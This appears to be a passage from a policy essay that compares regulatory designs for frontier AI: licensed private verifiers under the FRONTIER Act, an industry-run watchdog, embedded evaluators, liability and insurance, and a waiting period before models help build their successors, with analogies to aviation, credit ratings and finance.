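Even the FAA leaves much of the checking to manufacturers. It authorizes some Boeing employees to certify parts of a design on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software relying on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down.

The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the flight-control software in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorized employees who replied reported possible undue pressure.

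The FAA also made a serious mistake by waiting too long to act. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It had the authority to ground the planes but let them keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Flying remained generally safe under delegation. US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. But the FAA can learn from millions of flights a year and decades of accident investigations, whereas an AI regulator would often be judging a kind of model that nobody had used before.

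### Private verifiers with a government licence

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield suggested in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) that governments could draw on outside expertise without running every test themselves. The government would decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way of achieving it. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators.

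The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create such a market in the United States. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

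The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a verifier to judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, considering "the probability and magnitude" of both. Economists reach very different answers when they make this comparison. A verifier would have to choose its own value for a life or a faster cure, so two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model.

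Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this kind of verification, says competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science changes.

#### From a bad test to an appeal

Suppose a verifier finds that the imagined model could help criminals attack hospitals. The bill sets out what would happen next:

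1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't bury it.
2. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
3. If the verifier decides that a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
4. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
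5. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
6. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it by making a new finding, and the developer can challenge it in federal court.

The weak point is between the second and third steps. The bill fines developers that obstruct the verifier or fail to reply, but it has no specific penalty for declining to follow the advice. The Secretary's emergency power applies only once a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before then.

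The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes giving help with a cyber weapon if that help isn't publicly available, so the bill could close the gap in the state laws for attacks that a criminal directs personally.

The bill would also have changed how the government handled Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Secretary would have had to state the conditions for lifting the order, describe any fix for the problem, and send Congress a copy within three days. The bill makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might avoid it by citing another reason, such as access by foreign armies. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a temporary order, so an 18-day shutdown would probably end before any judge examined the evidence. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, but not temporary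 ones.

#### When the inspected company pays the inspector

Developers would choose their own verifiers. Credit-rating agencies work similarly, because the companies and banks that issue bonds pay for the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

The housing crash would have caused many downgrades even if the agencies had been careful. Better evidence about the effect of charging issuers comes from the 1970s, when Moody's began doing so four years before S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

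Letting developers choose their verifier makes this worse. If each of five verifiers had an independent 20% chance of approving a dangerous model, a developer that could find out their views in advance would have a 67% chance of finding at least one willing to approve it.

The bill offers some protection against this, because the Commerce Department would write conflict-of-interest rules and could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But disasters are rare, so the threat of losing a licence may not outweigh the gain from leniency. In an invented example, leniency wins a contract worth $20 million a year and adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a failure that costs the verifier a licence worth $200 million. The expected loss is only $2 million a year. The bill itself doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier,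 although the department could add a rule that does.

Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some immunity, few firms might enter the market, since one large claim could bankrupt them. But this immunity removes another reason for verifiers to be strict.

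A better remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat usually picked and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and that the factories cut their pollution. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, partly to prevent what it calls "evaluator shopping". Congress could add the same idea to the FRONTIER Act, though the danger of a new model is harder to measure than factory pollution.

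#### A gap before the verifiers arrive

The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so that duty might not start for 18 months or more. Yet the bill would override state laws on the same subjects without delay. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticised OpenAI's plan for federal rules for being far more specific about overriding the states than about measuring risk or creating the bodies to measure it.

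Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws and adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### A body run by the industry

Hassabis proposed his version in July. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which pay for it through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals from its decisions.

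Developers would at first share their models voluntarily with Demis Hassabis's proposed watchdog, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The leading companies would fund the watchdog, but independent technical experts and people from the open-source community would sit on its board, Fortune (2026) reports. The watchdog could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*.

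This body could pay its testers more than a government agency can, which would help with the shortage of skilled testers. But during the voluntary stage, the developer of the imagined model could read a worrying test result and release the model anyway. If the body later gained FINRA's powers, it could punish that developer. The developer could then appeal within the body, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the decision, so an AI body with the power to block releases might also need quick government approval.

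FINRA's record is mixed. It can fine firms and ban brokers from the business, but it failed to stop Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources that Stanford might be cheating investors. The SEC also missed the fraud for years, so the failure doesn't show that government would have done better. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that about half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those were working in the industry again within a year.

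FINRA also has an advantage that an AI body would lack. No ordinary brokerage firm can threaten FINRA's budget, and a firm that serves the public can't simply leave. If six developers funded an AI body equally, each would pay a sixth of its budget, and any of them could leave during the voluntary stage.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei suggested that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it would give them desks, badges and laptops, and Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment for OpenAI, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*. Amodei now wants a law requiring all frontier developers to do this, modeled on bank supervision.

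Evaluators inside the company could notice the imagined model's hacking skill during training, weeks before a formal test. They could also ask staff about their concerns. But they could not order the developer to stop the release, so it would have no order to appeal. They could only warn managers, and perhaps officials or the public if their agreement with the company allowed it.

The companies can also decide how much evaluators see. thezvi welcomes the commitments but reports that evaluators aren't getting everything an employee would, because companies want to protect trade secrets. David Beim of Columbia University found a different problem in bank supervision. His 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded that examiners deferred too readily to the banks they supervised. People who share an office with a company's staff every day may find it hard to stay independent.

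Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" because they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how this was done. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

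Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company may legitimately fire someone for leaking secrets, even to a safety group. But if staff don't know what they are allowed to tell an evaluator, they will share less. A law could define a protected channel for talking to evaluators and stop developers from ending an evaluator's access without a reason that a regulator accepts.

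Neither step would produce more evaluators. Gottheimer argues that outside testing groups lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. All four designs would recruit from the same small group of experts, many of whom already work for developers.

| Design | Who tests the imagined model | Who can stop it | Where the developer can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottheimer and Lawler's review | NSA | NSA, if it finishes on time | Probably a federal court |
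| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier that the developer chose | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | A hearing at the department, then a federal court |
| Hassabis's industry body | The body's own staff | At first, only the developer | If it copies FINRA, the SEC and then a federal court |
| Evaluators inside the company | The evaluators | Only the developer | No order to appeal |

### Liability and insurance

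A developer that must pay for enough of the harm it causes will take more care even if nobody inspects it. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability law. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not excuse them from liability.

Liability works badly when a company could cause more harm than its assets can cover, a problem Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets might cause a $500 billion disaster. A precaution costing $1 billion would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point, reducing the expected harm to society by $5 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so the precaution is worth only $500 million to its owners, and they refuse it.

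Governments could require developers to carry insurance. An insurer has reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge careless companies more. But it, too, cares only about the losses it has agreed to cover. If the developer in the example had to buy $20 billion of cover, the company and its insurer together would have $70 billion at stake. The precaution would be worth $700 million to them, which is still too little. Insurers are also reluctant to cover AI, so lawmakers might require cover that nobody will sell.

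Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear reactor site carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the reactor owners contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. A similar pool might encourage AI developers to monitor one another's safety. But such a pool can be too small to cover a major accident. The Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion.

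Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts charge developers extra for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters. If an accident did $100 million of damage but had a 1% chance of doing $500 billion, the court would add $5 billion, which a large developer could pay. This would give companies a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for, including human extinction, after which no court could collect anything. However, judges would have to estimate the 1%, and the method works only if a smaller accident happens first.

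### A wait before AI helps to build the next AI

If each model speeds up research on the next, people will have less and less time to study each one. Amodei therefore wants a law against using a much more capable model to advance its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Safety research would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI.

A toy example shows what this might do. Suppose that building each new model takes 12 months of work at normal speed, and that each model doubles the speed of research. A developer has just finished a model that works at twice the normal speed. Its successors would arrive after this many months:

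| Successor | With no wait | With a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 7.5 |
| Second | 9 | 12 |
| Third | 10.5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 11.25 | 16.5 |

The wait delays the developer by only six weeks at first, because it can keep using its older model. By the fourth successor, the delay has grown to more than five months. But progress still accelerates, and eventually the developer finishes several models within a single waiting period. People are then short of time to study each one again, and the agency would have to extend the wait. Real research may speed up much less than this, because experiments also need time and computing power. In that case, the wait matters less.

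Such a law would be hard to enforce from outside, because the restricted use takes place entirely within the company. Inspectors would need something like the evaluators' access to internal systems. Lawmakers would also have to define "much more capable", or a developer could avoid the restriction by advancing in many small steps.

Amodei's broader proposal would block training or deployment past certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. CAISSI or another qualified agency would set the levels, for which he has suggested no figures. This addresses racing more directly, but the testers would have a very demanding job.

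### Promises that rivals can believe

Rivals have little reason to rely on a company's own safety policy, because the company can rewrite it. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's recent measures, including postponing a training run, as experiments, not permanent commitments.

A financial penalty would make a firm's promise to test before release more believable. In the earlier example of two firms, where the first to release keeps 80% of the market, a firm gains at most $1.4 million by releasing early. If both firms deposited $1.5 million and lost it for breaking their promise, each would do better to test first. This works only if an outsider can tell whether the firms kept their promise.

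The law can also hold a company to its published policy, as California's law and the FRONTIER Act partly do. But this gives the company a reason to promise less. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law that is separate from its own safety policy. Minimum federal standards would limit how little a company could promise.

Competition policy is another obstacle. When rivals agree to delay their products, customers wait longer and may pay more, so such agreements can violate antitrust law. Representative Latta of Ohio submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) that would exempt companies that coordinate delays solely to reduce AI security risks, if they make a written submission first. A careful company might avoid even discussing a joint slowdown without an exemption, but a loose exemption could let the leading companies agree to hold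 back products that threaten their profits and claim safety as the reason. A government observer and a short time limit would make this harder.

### A cautious public developer

A government could build frontier models itself. A public developer would have no shareholders to satisfy and could take harm to third parties into account. Officials would also learn the technology by working on it, so the government would rely less on companies for advice.

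It would be extremely expensive. Anthropic's computing contracts alone cost about 3,000 times as much a year as CAISI. Models of AI races also give different results on whether a careful competitor slows the others down or just falls behind.

Governments are not always cautious either. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress broke it up in 1974 largely because the two jobs conflicted. A government that owned a leading AI developer might similarly regulate it too leniently, especially if the government was racing China, so the regulator would have to be a separate body.

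### Incumbents, officials and foreign rivals

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would help write the rules and then shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by placing its heaviest duties on the largest companies. If verification cost $20 million a year, that would be at most 0.6% of such a company's AI spending.

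But the exemption goes too far in one respect, because a company counts as large only if both its spending and its revenue are high. A company that spent $20 billion on a model and sold nothing would not need an auditor or a verifier. Congress could fix this by defining large companies by spending alone.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes a great deal about making AI behave well but nothing about the officials who could switch it off. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to consult the department's AI security chief but could ignore the advice. An administration could still use the power against a company it disliked. Requiring the security chief's agreement for any order lasting more than a few days would reduce this risk, but it would also let one more person block a justified order.

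The last objection is that American caution would help China. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A review before release delays sales but not research, so it shortens that lead only a little. A waiting period does delay research, and in the toy example it postpones the third successor by four and a half months. That would use up most of a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

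Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips, chip-making equipment and foreign data centres, and protecting American models from theft, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). This could work, but US policy has been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

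### Matching designs to failures

No design fixes every failure, and some only work together. For example, a waiting period needs inspectors inside the company, and evaluators who find a danger need an agency that can act on it.

| Design | Failure it addresses best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government review with power to block | External harm | Needs skilled testers, and officials can abuse it |
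| Licensed verifiers | Lack of expertise in government, and short-termism if investors can read the reports | Verifiers may try to please the developers that choose them |
| Industry-run body | Lack of expertise, and racing if it can coordinate a slowdown | Its funders may capture it |
| Evaluators inside companies | Information hidden from officials | No power to stop a release |
| Liability and insurance | External harm that victims can trace and companies can pay for | Does little about the largest disasters |
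| Waiting period | Uncertainty, by giving people time to study a model, and racing | Hard to enforce, and foreign rivals may not wait |
| Binding commitments | Racing | Companies may promise too little, and antitrust law may forbid agreements |
| Cautious public developer | External harm and lack of expertise | Very expensive, and governments race too |
| Written reasons, hearings and court review | Capture and political favouritism | May come too late for a short emergency order |
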